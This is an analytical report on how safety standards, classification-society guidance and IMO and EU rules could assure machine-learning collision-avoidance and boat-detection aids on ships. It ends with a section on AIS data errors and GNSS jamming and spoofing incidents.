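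Such rates work well for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Suppose a camera's power supply fails about once in 100,000 hours. Over 2,000 hours at sea, the chance of a failure is about 2 per cent. If the camera has a second, independent supply, the chance that both fail is about 0.04 per cent.

A network's mistakes are systematic, so the same input produces the same mistake every time. Suppose a detector never recognises grey inflatable boats but finds everything else. It misses 0.1 per cent of boats where one in a thousand is a grey inflatable, and 20 per cent on a coast where one in five is, with the same software. A second copy of the network would not help, because it would miss the same boats. A miss rate is still meaningful for a network, but only for a stated mix of boats and conditions, which is why the engineers insist so much on the operational design domain.

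IEC 61508 also covers systematic faults. For ordinary software, it relies on careful specification, review and testing to prevent them. These methods are hard to apply to a neural network, because the way it handles grey boats, for example, isn't written in a line of code that a reviewer could check.

One response is to analyse the whole system for hazards, including those that arise when nothing has broken, using a method such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what, and with what information. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe if taken, omitted or mistimed, and for why this might happen.

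On the ship with the boat detector, one unsafe action is to hold course with a small boat ahead. The detector may have missed the boat, or found it and then dropped it from the display when sunlight hit the lens. Or the officer may have muted the alerts an hour earlier because of false alarms, or never learned that the system doesn't cover boats under 6 metres. In most of these cases every component could meet its specification, so an engineer who looked only at failure rates would overlook them.

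Barker and colleagues accept that STPA finds such hazards, but they complain that it often provides no way to turn them into requirements that someone can test. They propose to fill this gap with IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 that supplements IEC 61508 for AI. It sorts AI in two ways. The level reflects how much control the AI has, from making automatic decisions in a safety function down to having no effect on the system's behaviour. The class reflects how far engineers can assure the technology:

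- Class 1 AI behaves predictably enough for existing safety standards to cover it, as a system of fixed rules usually does.
- Class 2 AI needs extra methods, but engineers can identify them. Most learned detectors that stay unchanged in service would belong here.
- Class 3 AI has no accepted method of reducing its risk far enough. An example is a controller that keeps learning by trial and error while the ship is at sea.

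Barker and colleagues apply this classification to a collision-avoidance system on an autonomous ship. They put the system in Class 2 because a neural network interprets camera images, radar provides a second source of data, and the network does not learn at sea. They would not use Class 3 technology by itself for a safety function. A designer can often move such technology down a class by stopping it from learning in service, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a safe fallback.

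The level depends on how a ship uses the software as well as on the software itself. A boat detector that adds to a full lookout arguably has only an indirect effect on safety. If the company starts to count the detector as part of the lookout, it becomes part of a safety function and needs much stronger evidence. Barker and colleagues recommend a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which a ship starts with close human control and narrow limits, which its operator relaxes as evidence accumulates.

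This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest part undone. Barker and colleagues' worked example lists what a developer must specify about the data, including the amount, the weather conditions, the types of object and the minimum number of people labelling them, but gives no figure for any of these. IEC TR 5469 is also only a technical report, so suppliers can't yet obtain a certificate against it as they can against a standard.

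### What classification societies ask for

*Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) is a non-binding guidance note from the French classification society Bureau Veritas. It lists 18 documents for a supplier and an operator to submit, covering intended use, risks, data, model design, testing, monitoring and maintenance. The supplier tests the model, and the operator then tests the complete learned system in real conditions, including with failed sensors and outside its intended domain.

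Bureau Veritas illustrates each document with an example, usually from a system that navigates a ship under human supervision. The example system needs visibility above 2 nautical miles and at least 90 per cent of its sensor data. Its model must reach an accuracy of 0.90 in general and 0.80 on inputs unlike its training data. The crew must be able to override it within a second.

Some of these examples would be poor models for a boat detector. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can be misleadingly high when the important objects are rare. If one picture in 20 contains a small boat, software that always outputs "no boat" is 95 per cent accurate and passes easily. On unfamiliar inputs, the example system averages 0.82, but its lowest score is 0.76, which is below the limit. The example data also contain few small vessels and come mostly from daylight hours. Bureau Veritas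 is right to make suppliers disclose such gaps, but the gaps still affect the detector.

The more valuable parts of NI692 give the society some power. Bureau Veritas can question or reject a supplier's pass marks, and it suggests it might refuse a maximum error rate of 0.3. An operator must provide automatic safeguards against poor input data, unusual behaviour and use outside the intended domain. A system needs a new approval if an update changes the conditions it is supposed to work in, so a detector approved for the North Sea could not be extended to West Africa by a software update alone.

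Bureau Veritas excludes the integration of a learned system into a larger one. This matters little for a camera with its own screen, but far more when avoidance software relies on the camera's detections, since a missed kayak can then lead to bad steering advice. The operator must test whether the system is compatible with the equipment around it, but someone else must show that the combination is safe.

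Language models are also outside its scope, so a supplier of a bridge assistant that answered the officer's questions in plain English would need another route to approval. AMLAS is not an obvious one, because Paterson and colleagues designed it primarily for more traditional models. Bureau Veritas refers suppliers to a separate set of rules for cybersecurity.

DNV pays more attention to the larger system. Its recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) describes how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that it meets them. In a presentation for DNV, Hafver (2025) recommends a systems approach to deal with complexity, frequent updates to deal with change, and that engineers work explicitly with risk and uncertainty where knowledge is lacking.

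DNV's 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that a one-off assessment is not enough. It calls for a model of the whole system, including people and surroundings, and a risk model that breaks the system into manageable parts. It also requires claims to be linked to evidence that engineers keep up to date. DNV's *AssuranceOps building confidence in evolving AI* compares the resulting set of claims and evidence to a case in court and gives the example claim "The ship can navigate safely in fog".

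That claim is about the ship, so a good score from the camera alone could never establish it. Engineers would also have to consider the radar, the speed, the sound signals and what the officer does when the camera and radar give conflicting readings. This broader approach makes requirements difficult to compare because they are specific to each case. Two suppliers could both follow DNV's practice faithfully and end up with different pass marks for similar cameras.

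The Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass) is the most specific about conditions at sea. In *Why AI in maritime safety requires class discipline* (Cyprus Shipping News, 2026), IRClass senior surveyor Anil Kumar Korupoju wants suppliers to test their systems on real routes and in different seasons, including among clusters of fishing boats, in restricted visibility and in encounters where the COLREGs are ambiguous. Suppliers should also record how the system fails when sensors drop out, satellite positions degrade or someone broadcasts false AIS data.

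Korupoju is particularly worried about gradual decline. A broken radar is obvious, but a detector that gets slightly worse as its camera drifts out of adjustment may still seem reliable. IRClass therefore requires suppliers to be able to restore an earlier approved version quickly, and it reassesses a system after significant updates, a change of operating domain or a material drift in performance. Korupoju considers it premature to remove people from safety-critical decisions until systems have proved reliable in rare but serious situations.

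### Weak evidence in a complete argument

A safety case can be complete and still be wrong, because its structure shows that every claim has some evidence but not whether that evidence is good.

The stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. One of its requirements is an equal number of samples for every road sign. The data contain too few signs warning of particular wild animals, so the developers merge these into a single class, which formally meets the requirement. They also start from a network for a truck because they believe that its surroundings are similar enough to a car's. This is a teaching example, and Paterson and colleagues would presumably demand more of a real project. But a supplier in a hurry could do the same with boats, merging canoes, inflatables and rowing boats into "small craft" to get a balanced data set that might contain only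 a dozen canoes.

Engineers reply that this is a reason to write the argument down. A reviewer who has the data log, and not just a score of 0.90, can check how many canoes the data includes. AMLAS also lets engineers attach a separate argument about how much confidence a piece of evidence deserves. Haugen (2025) makes a similar point for DNV in *Building Confidence*, stressing that engineers should objectively assess the strength of the knowledge behind a case. If the evidence is good for daylight but weak for night, the society can approve the detector for daylight only.

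This is a good answer if the reviewer has the time, skill and independence to use it. Under NI692, the supplier and the operator do the testing, and Bureau Veritas reviews their documents. Such a reviewer can more easily notice that a test is missing than that a test makes the system look better than it is. IRClass describes a stronger process for riskier systems, with simulation analysis, checks during installation and audits in service. A classification society could do better still by keeping its own secret set of test images, because suppliers couldn't tune their models to them.

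Engineers also expect evidence to improve once a system is in service. Evidence about false alerts will, because officers notice them and can report them. Evidence about missed boats is much harder to collect, because an officer who also missed the boat has nothing to report. In one of Bureau Veritas's examples, the log for an hour in heavy rain records the system's average error rate as 0.064, with no explanation of how anyone on board would know the right answers. Radar would reveal only some of the misses, so an operator would probably have to pay people to review samples of the recorded video.

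Even excellent evidence must be measured against a target. Hawkins and colleagues expect experts or regulators to set the acceptable level of risk before AMLAS begins. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, a York thesis on crewless vessels, argues for safety cases over compliance with detailed rules, but notes that IMO's instruments contain no clear framework for acceptable levels of safety. The boat detector's supplier chose a target of 95 per cent. A competitor could choose 85 per cent and write an equally careful safety case, and a flag administration would have no agreed figure to justify rejecting it.

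## The case that binding performance standards must come first

When two suppliers propose different performance targets, a flag administration can consult agreed figures for most bridge equipment, such as those IMO has set for radar accuracy. A laboratory then tests the equipment against the same figures regardless of who built it. Nobody has agreed such figures for boat detectors that use machine learning. People who want standards first argue that, until somebody does, approval will depend on how well the supplier argues and which official reads the argument.

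Voluntary guidance leaves this gap open. Bureau Veritas wants deep learning systems to be monitored constantly so that they stay within acceptable limits, but the supplier proposes those limits. A supplier who dislikes one classification society's response can try another.

The European Union has come closest to officially stating this view, but even there, governments have asked for something weaker than a binding rule.

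### The European proposals at IMO

Austria and other states submitted a paper, MSC 111/21/2, to the 111th session of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, held from 13 to 22 May 2026, on the urgent need for performance standards for AI in navigation, radio and other ship equipment. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) summarises it in a notice, *Full IMO Paper*, as a call for robust, formal standards to ensure safety, reliability and human control. The federation has its own interest in the subject because, according to its *IMO Briefing Paper*, embedded AI may affect the search and detection equipment on rescue vessels and aircraft, and the systems that rescue coordinators use ashore.

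The European Commission has published a more detailed plan, a draft submission to the same session in the names of the Commission and all 27 member states. The draft was written for a deadline of 10 February 2026, but the Commission sent it to the Council of the EU on 29 July, two months after the session had ended. It is addressed to agenda item 19, under which the Committee takes on new work. IMO's report of the session lists no AI proposal under that item and records no decision on the detailed plan. The Committee instead discussed the paper from Austria and others under "any other business". The European governments probably chose to test opinion with a discussion paper before making a formal proposal.

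Under that plan, an IMO sub-committee would write a recommendation over two sessions, in 2027 and 2028. It would cover AI that performs a safety function in SOLAS-required bridge and radio equipment. The Commission lists five subjects: risk management; data quality; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; human oversight and transparency; and traceability and documentation.

The Commission's main argument is that, without a standard, the bodies that certify equipment must either reject a radar that contains a learned classifier or approve it on criteria of their own. Shipowners then can't tell whether their equipment complies with SOLAS, and may be liable if it fails. Meanwhile, national and regional authorities are considering their own requirements, so a manufacturer could have to meet several different sets.

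The Commission describes the problem fairly but overstates it in claiming that without standards nobody can feasibly show that such equipment is safe. A supplier can show that a detector meets a stated target in stated waters. But without standards, nobody can compare that result with a competitor's or say whether the target was high enough. The Commission also gives little support for its claim of urgency. It names no accident that a learned system caused, and one of its two sources on the growth of AI at sea is an article by Orca AI, a company that sells such systems. Regulators shouldn't have to wait for a collision, but with no failures to study they would be guessing which requirements matter most.

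The five subjects also fall well short of a performance standard like those for radar, because none includes a numerical requirement. A manufacturer could manage risks, document data and train users properly and still sell a detector that misses one boat in five. The sub-committee would presumably add figures later, and setting them would be the hard part of its work.

The Committee responded cautiously. One view was that the issue was important but that a formal proposal at the next meeting would be premature. Another was that AI could make navigation safer and was already widely used, and that any standard should also cover the companies ashore that supply and run it. The Committee noted the paper and invited states to work with its sponsors on a proposal for a "non-mandatory instrument regarding the use of AI systems in safety-critical equipment".

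That is more a postponement than a rejection. At the same session, the Committee generally supported the aim of revising the guidelines on using AIS, but declined to start the work and asked for a better proposal. But its choice of a non-mandatory instrument does matter. The Committee has also joined work on a non-mandatory cybersecurity code, due in 2028, and the MASS Code is voluntary too. IMO seems to prefer trying out new digital rules before making them mandatory.

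The Committee had made no further decision as of 5 December 2026, because its next session was provisionally set for 14 to 18 December. The following session is due in June 2027. If the Committee approves the work then, and the sub-committee still needs two annual sessions, a recommendation could be ready in 2028 at the earliest, but 2029 is more likely.

### How a recommendation comes to bind a manufacturer

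An IMO performance standard can be called a "recommendation" and still be binding in effect, because SOLAS requires ships to carry certain navigation equipment, and requires that equipment to be of an approved type and to meet standards no weaker than those IMO has adopted. The Commission's plan relies on this requirement. IMO would adopt the AI standard by resolution, and administrations would apply it whenever they approved a radar or electronic chart system that uses AI.

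The Marine Equipment Directive of 2014 governs type approval in the EU. A manufacturer gives a specimen and its technical file to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to test such products. If the specimen passes and the manufacturer shows that its production line will produce identical units, the product can carry a wheel-shaped mark, and ships under any member state's flag can fit it.

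About once a year, the Commission reissues a regulation listing the requirements and tests for each type of equipment. Under the 2025 edition, type approval requires compliance with the relevant international conventions and resolutions as well as the listed testing standards (European Union, 2025). An IMO resolution on AI could therefore become a condition of sale in Europe even if IMO called it voluntary. The Commission recognises this, citing a judgment of the EU's highest court that an instrument not binding under international law can still have legal effects if it can decisively influence EU legislation.

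Type approval suits a radar because each unit should behave much like the one tested, wherever the ship goes. Copies of a neural network are even more alike, but how well a detector works depends on the boats around it. A useful certificate would have to state the conditions under which the test results hold, and somebody would have to check that the ship stayed within them.

Manufacturers must report any change that might affect an approved product's compliance. This is manageable for a radar whose design changes every few years, but a supplier who retrains a detector every month would need either a very fast notified body or an agreed test for deciding which updates are minor.

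The Commission expects no significant extra cost for industry, but in the checklist attached to its draft, it answers "yes" to whether certification could be compromised or delayed, because approvers may have more criteria to check. If a learned feature does prevent collisions, each month of delay leaves ships at greater risk of collision and also costs money.

The plan also has a large gap because it defines navigational equipment as equipment that SOLAS requires, which doesn't include cameras that spot boats. A learned classifier inside a radar would have to meet the standard, but a separate camera with its own screen, such as Orca AI's SeaPod, apparently would not. Suppliers would then have a reason to sell learned functions as separate devices, even though an officer might rely on them just as much. The reference to "other ship systems and equipment" in the paper from Austria and others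 might close this gap.

Even when AI is built into a radar, the standard would apply only if it performed a safety function, meaning one whose failure would endanger people, property or the environment. A supplier could argue that the lookout remains responsible for seeing boats, so the AI endangers nobody by missing one. The drafters could rule out this argument by judging a function on how officers can be expected to use it, regardless of what the manual says.

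### The AI Act's indirect route to the bridge

The EU needs IMO even though it already has a general law on AI, the AI Act. The Act places duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in products that need approval from an outside body. A collision alarm based on machine learning in a type-approved radar fits that description.

Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to marine equipment, though. One of them, Article 105, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it promotes international standards for marine equipment or adopts its own technical specifications. A manufacturer who builds a neural network into an electronic chart system therefore doesn't have to meet those requirements until they appear in a marine standard.

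That explains much of the Commission's plan, whose five subjects closely follow the Act's list of requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission also considers that only the Union may act on the matter, because a new IMO standard could alter EU law. This is why the draft lists the member states as joint sponsors.

The EU could write its own specifications if IMO did nothing, but the directive permits this only in exceptional circumstances, to avoid a serious threat to safety, health or the environment. Without a casualty as evidence, the Commission would struggle to prove such a threat. The result would also be the regional rule that it warns against. An EU-flagged ship would need one version of a radar, while a Panama-flagged ship on the same route could use another.

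### What the MASS Code asks of software

Governments already have an international text on software that takes over work from a crew. At the May session, the Committee adopted IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect as a voluntary instrument on 1 July. It is the best indication of what binding rules for learned systems might look like.

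Suppose an owner wants a containership to keep itself clear of traffic in open water, with an officer still on board. The owner first writes a "concept of operations" that describes the ship, its waters, and the division of work between software and people. The flag administration uses this to approve a preliminary design and a plan for verification and validation. Simulations and tests of the individual systems follow. If the administration accepts the results, it can issue a provisional certificate for sea trials in a stated area and period. The ship gets its full certificate after final approval, and surveyors return every year. These stages can overlap.

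The basic criterion, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", is sensible, but the Code leaves the applicant and the administration to agree on detailed criteria for meeting it. Two administrations could therefore set different pass marks for the same avoidance software, just as two suppliers could for a boat detector.

The Code deals more thoroughly with what happens when something goes wrong. Each autonomous system has an operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". If the camera ices over, the camera system has left its domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope because the radar works and the officer can see. Under the Code, this is a degraded state. If fog then closes in, the ship may leave its envelope too. It should then enter a fallback state and inform the crew. The designers will have defined, tested and assessed this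 state for risk in advance. Stopping might be a suitable fallback in open water, but in a busy channel it could be worse than carrying on, so a ship may need several fallback states. If the fallback also fails, the crew turns to a contingency plan.

A company could usefully write a similar plan for a crewed ship that relies on a boat detector. It might require the officer to call a second lookout and slow down whenever the camera stops working.

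People must also be able to override the software, which the Code defines as taking over functions under autonomous or remote control. The crew should be able to interpret the software's outputs, check its decisions and intervene, with "ample time" to understand the situation first. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation. The Code does not specify how many seconds or minutes a takeover should allow, and a specified time would not establish whether a tired or distracted officer could manage one.

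The Code's chapter on software consists of eight principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the absence of unintended bias. The passage on bias is a one-sentence instruction to developers to prevent it. For a boat detector, the most important bias would be a tendency to miss types of boat that are rare in the training pictures, but the Code provides no way to measure this tendency and sets no limit on it.

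The Code's explainability requirement can be read strictly or leniently. Under the Code, software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes". An official who took this literally could refuse almost any deep neural network, since nobody can fully trace why it marks one grey smudge as a boat and ignores another. Under the next sentence, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers made it, which a well-documented network could satisfy. Both readings are defensible, and a manufacturer cannot tell from the Code which one an administration will choose.

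A footnote lists standards that can help to show compliance. They cover functional safety, integrated navigation systems, data interfaces, software quality and cyber risk, but none is specific to machine learning. The list includes IEC 61508 but not IEC TR 5469, the technical report that extends IEC 61508 to AI. A supplier can still use that report or AMLAS, and the chapter on risk assessment refers to STPA. But an official could not learn from the listed standards how many test images are enough.

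The provisions on updates have a similar weakness. The Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, and its examples include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss boats that the old version detected. These are only examples, so an administration could still insist on a survey, but a rule written for machine-learning software would include detection performance.

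The Commission argued in its draft that the autonomous-ship framework would not provide adequate procedures for assessing the reliability, robustness, transparency, cybersecurity or human oversight of AI in navigation equipment. The finished Code has a passage on each of these subjects, but the criticism still holds for the chapters on system design and software, which list the qualities a system should have without giving an agreed method of measuring them.

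### Whether the Code reaches a crewed bridge

It isn't clear that these provisions apply to decision support. The Code covers cargo ships with systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, where the flag administration considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient. The preamble states that a ship becomes a MASS through autonomous or remotely operated technology "augmenting or replacing" functions that the crew would otherwise perform, not through enhanced automation.

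The Code could apply to an ordinary crewed ship with a camera that uses machine learning, although it seems to leave out a camera that only advises. Under its definitions, a system is autonomous if it can determine "control actions" without human intervention, and these include acquiring and analysing information as well as making and carrying out decisions. A boat detector that augments the lookout acquires and analyses pictures without human help. Under the Code, the provisions should also apply to individual autonomous functions on a ship where people aboard do everything else.

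That reading proves too much. A standard radar also collects echoes and analyses them on its own, so almost every cargo ship would become a MASS, and the preamble's exception for enhanced automation would mean very little. The Code also defines control as purposeful action on or in a process, and drawing a box on a screen hardly qualifies. The narrower reading therefore seems better, though it leaves some products in doubt:

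| Function on a cargo ship with an officer on watch | Does the Code apply? |
|---|---|
| Radar tracks ships and sounds a CPA alarm | No. This is ordinary automation, and IMO has standards for it |
| Learned camera marks boats on a screen | Probably not, unless the flag administration finds the existing rules insufficient |
| Software recommends a turn and the officer decides | Unclear. The software analyses the situation and selects a manoeuvre, but does not carry it out |
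| Software makes the turn unless the officer stops it | Yes, if the administration finds the existing rules insufficient |

Whether the Code should apply can also change while the software stays the same. If a company removes the night lookout because the camera is on, the camera has started to do part of the crew's job, and the case for applying the Code becomes much stronger. An administration may not learn of the change unless it asks how the crew uses the equipment.

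The Code also does not cover passenger ships, so it excludes a ferry with collision-avoidance software even if the software steers. Governments are only invited to apply it to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, as far as practicable. It therefore does not cover most machine-learning aids that advise bridge crews today, and making it mandatory would not by itself change that.

### The timetable to a mandatory code

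The Committee intends to spend several years learning from the voluntary Code, in what it calls an experience-building phase. Its working group ran out of time to design the phase in May, so states are to send proposals to the December session. The group will also work then on a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository.

According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), work on the mandatory Code is due in 2028, along with a new SOLAS chapter to give it force. The Committee hopes to adopt the Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reports that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group kept the earlier date but accepted that it might need revisiting. One view in the Committee was that the quality of the rules should come before the 2030 target.

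Japan suggested a standard feedback form for the experience-building phase, South Korea suggested a three-stage plan modelled on IMO's experience with ballast water, and One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, suggested standardised data collection with strict deadlines. All of this would help, but the phase will gather experience from the wrong ships for assessing decision support. Few ships yet operate without crews or under remote control, and the second stage of Japan's large national project used four vessels. By contrast, one company, Orca AI, says that its cameras are on more than 1,200 ships, but most of these will have no reason to report anything because the Code does not apply to them.

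IMO could ask for reports from those ships as well. A simple form recording the type of system, hours of use, false alerts and any serious misses would produce more evidence on learned detectors than the whole autonomous fleet is likely to provide by 2030. Crews still would not report boats that nobody saw, but after an accident investigators would at least know which systems were on board.

### Whether early standards would freeze the technology

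The main objection to binding standards is that they would lock in today's methods just as those methods are changing fastest. IMO is slow to amend its rules. Changes to SOLAS normally enter into force on a four-year cycle, and the current radar standard for new sets has applied since 2008. The Committee has noted that industry standards and the IMO instruments that refer to them are updated on different schedules, so the references can fall out of date. In May it dropped the question of how to fix this because it had received no proposals for two sessions in a row.

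Supporters of goal-based rules answer that a regulator should specify the result and leave the method to engineers. The MASS Code follows this approach. It is meant to be technology-neutral and to avoid unintended barriers to new applications. A designer who finds a better sensor than a camera doesn't have to wait for IMO to approve that type of sensor.

The objection is stronger against standards that prescribe technology than against standards that limit errors. A rule that a detector must use a camera of a certain resolution, or training data of a certain size, would be outdated within a few years. A limit on missed boats and false alerts, like the one in the boat detector's safety case, would not, because it would apply equally to a neural network, a better radar or something not yet invented. Such a limit is also a goal, but a laboratory can test it because it is numerical. The MASS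 Code's software chapter therefore doesn't need to be vague to be technology-neutral.

Numerical standards also have problems. Somebody would have to collect a representative set of encounters, keep it secret from suppliers and replace it as boats and waters change. Suppliers would concentrate on whatever the test measured. If states chose a pass mark now, with so little public evidence of how well current systems perform, they could set it low enough to be meaningless or high enough to keep useful cameras off ships.

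Requiring manufacturers to disclose performance would avoid most of the difficulty of setting a pass mark. The radar standard already requires them to tell officers how much rain and rough seas reduce detection. IMO could likewise require manufacturers of learned detectors to disclose recall and false alerts by boat size, light and sea state, measured on a common test by someone other than the supplier. This would not delay a good camera for long, and owners and insurers could finally compare products. States could then use the results to set a pass mark.

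If a camera only adds to a full lookout, it seems right to allow its use before setting a binding pass mark. But a company that wants to replace a lookout with the camera should have to meet a binding pass mark first, because the ship loses a person keeping watch whether or not the detector is good.

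## Whether the position and traffic data can be trusted

A pass mark for a learned system would be based on the assumption that its inputs are roughly true. That assumption is usually safe for a camera, but less so for the positions that ships broadcast over AIS, which traffic prediction, avoidance advice and monitoring from shore depend on heavily. Ships get those positions from weak satellite signals, which anyone with a strong enough transmitter can drown out or imitate. If a position is false, the software gives bad advice even when it processes the data correctly.

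### How a ship reports its position

An AIS position report is 168 bits long, the equivalent of 21 typed characters. The ship's transponder assembles it from bridge instrument readings and broadcasts it on two VHF radio frequencies, 161.975 and 162.025 MHz (Cichocki and Neumann, 2026). Ships in range take turns transmitting in short time slots, which their transponders normally time using GNSS. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) lists the report's main fields. Other AIS messages carry the ship's name, size and voyage details.

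| Information | Where it comes from | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Position, course and speed over the ground | Satellite receiver | False or missing during interference |
| Heading and rate of turn | Compass and turn sensor | A faulty or disconnected sensor |
| Identity number, name and dimensions | Whoever installed the equipment | A placeholder, or a number that two ships share |
| Status, such as "at anchor" | Officer | Nobody updated it |
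| Destination, arrival time and draught | Officer, typing free text | Odd abbreviations, missing units |

One bit in an AIS position report shows whether the position is accurate to within 10 metres, and another shows whether the receiver is checking its satellites against each other. Neither gives much protection against spoofing, because good counterfeit signals agree with each other.

Crews often fill in the typed AIS fields badly. European governments and several shipping bodies told IMO in February 2026 that only 37 per cent of 2,115 ships arriving at Rotterdam had entered the port's standard code. The others used more than 30 different versions. Nobody can be sure which time zone an arrival time refers to, and most ships give no unit for their draught. The sponsors wanted officers to choose from lists instead, but the Maritime Safety Committee declined in May to start this work. These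 errors seldom matter when two ships cross in open water, but near a port an officer may use another ship's destination to decide whether to follow or overtake it. The errors also matter more to any model that learns from AIS archives.

AIS leaves out small craft below the tonnage limits, warships (which are exempt), and ships whose crews switch the transmitter off to avoid attention. Only a camera, a radar or a lookout can find them.

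### How often the reports are wrong

The most thorough recent measurement is a Georgia Tech study, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), which analysed reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The study used a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, to predict each ship's next position from its course and speed, then compared the prediction with the next report.

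Before filtering, 98.5 per cent of the reports were within 5 kilometres of the predicted position. But 36.1 per cent of the vessels had at least one report that was further off than that, and 9.2 per cent had at least one that was off by more than 50 kilometres. Just under 8 per cent of the intervals between a ship's reports lasted seven minutes or more, long enough for a ship making 15 knots to travel 1.75 nautical miles.

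An officer a few miles from a ship receives more complete data than this, because much of the Georgia Tech data came from satellites, which miss messages when thousands of ships transmit at once. The gaps therefore mainly affect archives and stations ashore. The 5-kilometre errors are not the most dangerous ones on a bridge, because an officer will probably notice a ship that appears in the middle of a desert. An error of a few hundred metres is much harder to notice, and the study cannot measure how often these occur, because ordinary timing errors and reflected signals can cause errors just as large.

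To find spoofing, Raymaker and colleagues looked for ships whose reports were impossible for a sustained period. They flagged any minute in which the reports put a ship on land, above 60 knots or more than 5 kilometres from its predicted track. An episode began when at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window were impossible, and ended after two hours without impossible reports. They found 17,936 episodes, with a median duration of 40 minutes, on 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7 per cent of the fleet.

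A spoofing transmitter affects every receiver in its area, whereas a faulty transponder affects only one ship. Researchers therefore drew a line between each ship's last good position before a run of bad positions and its first good position afterwards, then looked for places where the lines of different ships crossed. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen matched incidents already documented by others. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand, so crowded traffic rarely causes false alarms.

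However, the size of a hotspot depends greatly on how ships are counted. At its monthly peak, the Gulf of Mexico hotspot contained 13 ships under the strict rule and 1,196 if a single impossible report was enough to count a ship. Winkel and colleagues instead required at least two ships to jump from the same area to almost exactly the same false point, typically within 10 metres. They found clear patterns in the Baltic, in the Black Sea and off Haifa, where ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. They also found a daily pattern around Amsterdam that was probably an artefact of the data. They conclude that AIS records alone can't prove spoofing.

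PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) reports that the tracking company Windward counted 124,235 vessels affected by jamming in the third quarter of 2026. That is 47 times the number in the Georgia Tech study. Interference has spread since early 2025, but much of the difference must come from what was counted, because Raymaker and colleagues excluded jamming and short episodes.

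### Why the back-up fails at the same moment

A satellite receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts that time into a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so every distance contains the same unknown error. If the receiver is at **x**, satellite *i* is at **s**ᵢ, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error, the measured distance is

$$\rho_i = |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i| + c\,b$$

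The receiver needs four satellites because it has four unknowns to solve for: three position coordinates and its clock error. It calculates them from the arrival times of the signals, so anyone who controls those times can make it compute a false position, a false time, or both.

In the worst areas, jamming and spoofing work together. Ramsey Faragher, who runs the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that a powerful jammer first hides the real satellite signals. The receiver loses its lock and searches for anything that resembles a satellite signal. It then finds the spoofer's signals, which are stronger than the jamming, and uses them.

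The false position then spreads to the ship's chart and, through AIS, to other ships. In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, Kassas describes the result as fleets of "ghost ships" that look real to other crews. An officer who checks the chart position against the ship's own AIS position would find that they match, because both come from the same receiver.

A second GPS receiver adds little protection against jamming. If two sets were as reliable as the camera's two power supplies, the chance that both break down independently would again be 0.04 per cent. But if the ship also has a 1 per cent chance of sailing into jamming that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.04 per cent, and a third set of the same kind would barely reduce it. Engineers call the loss of several sets to a single cause a common-cause failure. It is easy to overlook in a safety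 case that treats GPS, the chart and AIS as three independent sources of evidence.

Hellenic Shipping News' *Case study for onboard safety meeting* describes an investigated grounding in the eastern Mediterranean. At about 20:20 one December evening, both GPS sets and everything connected to them raised alarms and displayed wrong positions. The officer of the watch switched the electronic chart to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from course and speed. The ship was too far from land for a radar fix, so the officer asked the local navy for its position, and later plotted radar ranges and bearings as the ship neared the coast.

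The master took over at 22:30, and soon afterwards the officer stopped checking the position with the navy. The crew kept acknowledging the alarms as they returned. When port control sent the ship to an anchorage, the ship was about 2 nautical miles east of its position on the chart. It hit a reef at 8 knots. The shore station had warned the ship by radio shortly before, but nobody heard the message because the radio was also connected to the GPS and was sounding alarms. The satellite phones and email had failed too, and the crew reported the accident on someone's mobile phone.

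The investigation established that local armed forces had jammed the signal. It also found that nobody had warned ships, that the bridge team had never visited the port, and that the master had not added anyone to the watch when the workload rose. Jamming started the sequence of events, but the crew had known for hours before the grounding that the GPS was unreliable.

### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

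Faragher counts two groundings and one collision caused by interference in 2025, and puts their total cost close to $100 million. RNTF, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, mentions groundings, collisions and fires "attributed to GPS spoofing" in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), but that wording could describe anything from an investigator's finding to a guess.

The best-known case is that of the container ship *MSC Antonia*. On 10 May 2025, it left its intended course from Sudan to Jeddah and ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. It stayed there for more than five weeks.

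There is good evidence that the *MSC Antonia*'s satellite position was false before it grounded. According to gCaptain, ships in the Red Sea had sent the UK's maritime reporting centre several matching accounts of hours-long interference the day before the grounding. The ship's AIS track also jumped on to straight lines before it grounded, and Raymaker and colleagues found other ships' tracks following the same lines at the same place in January 2025.

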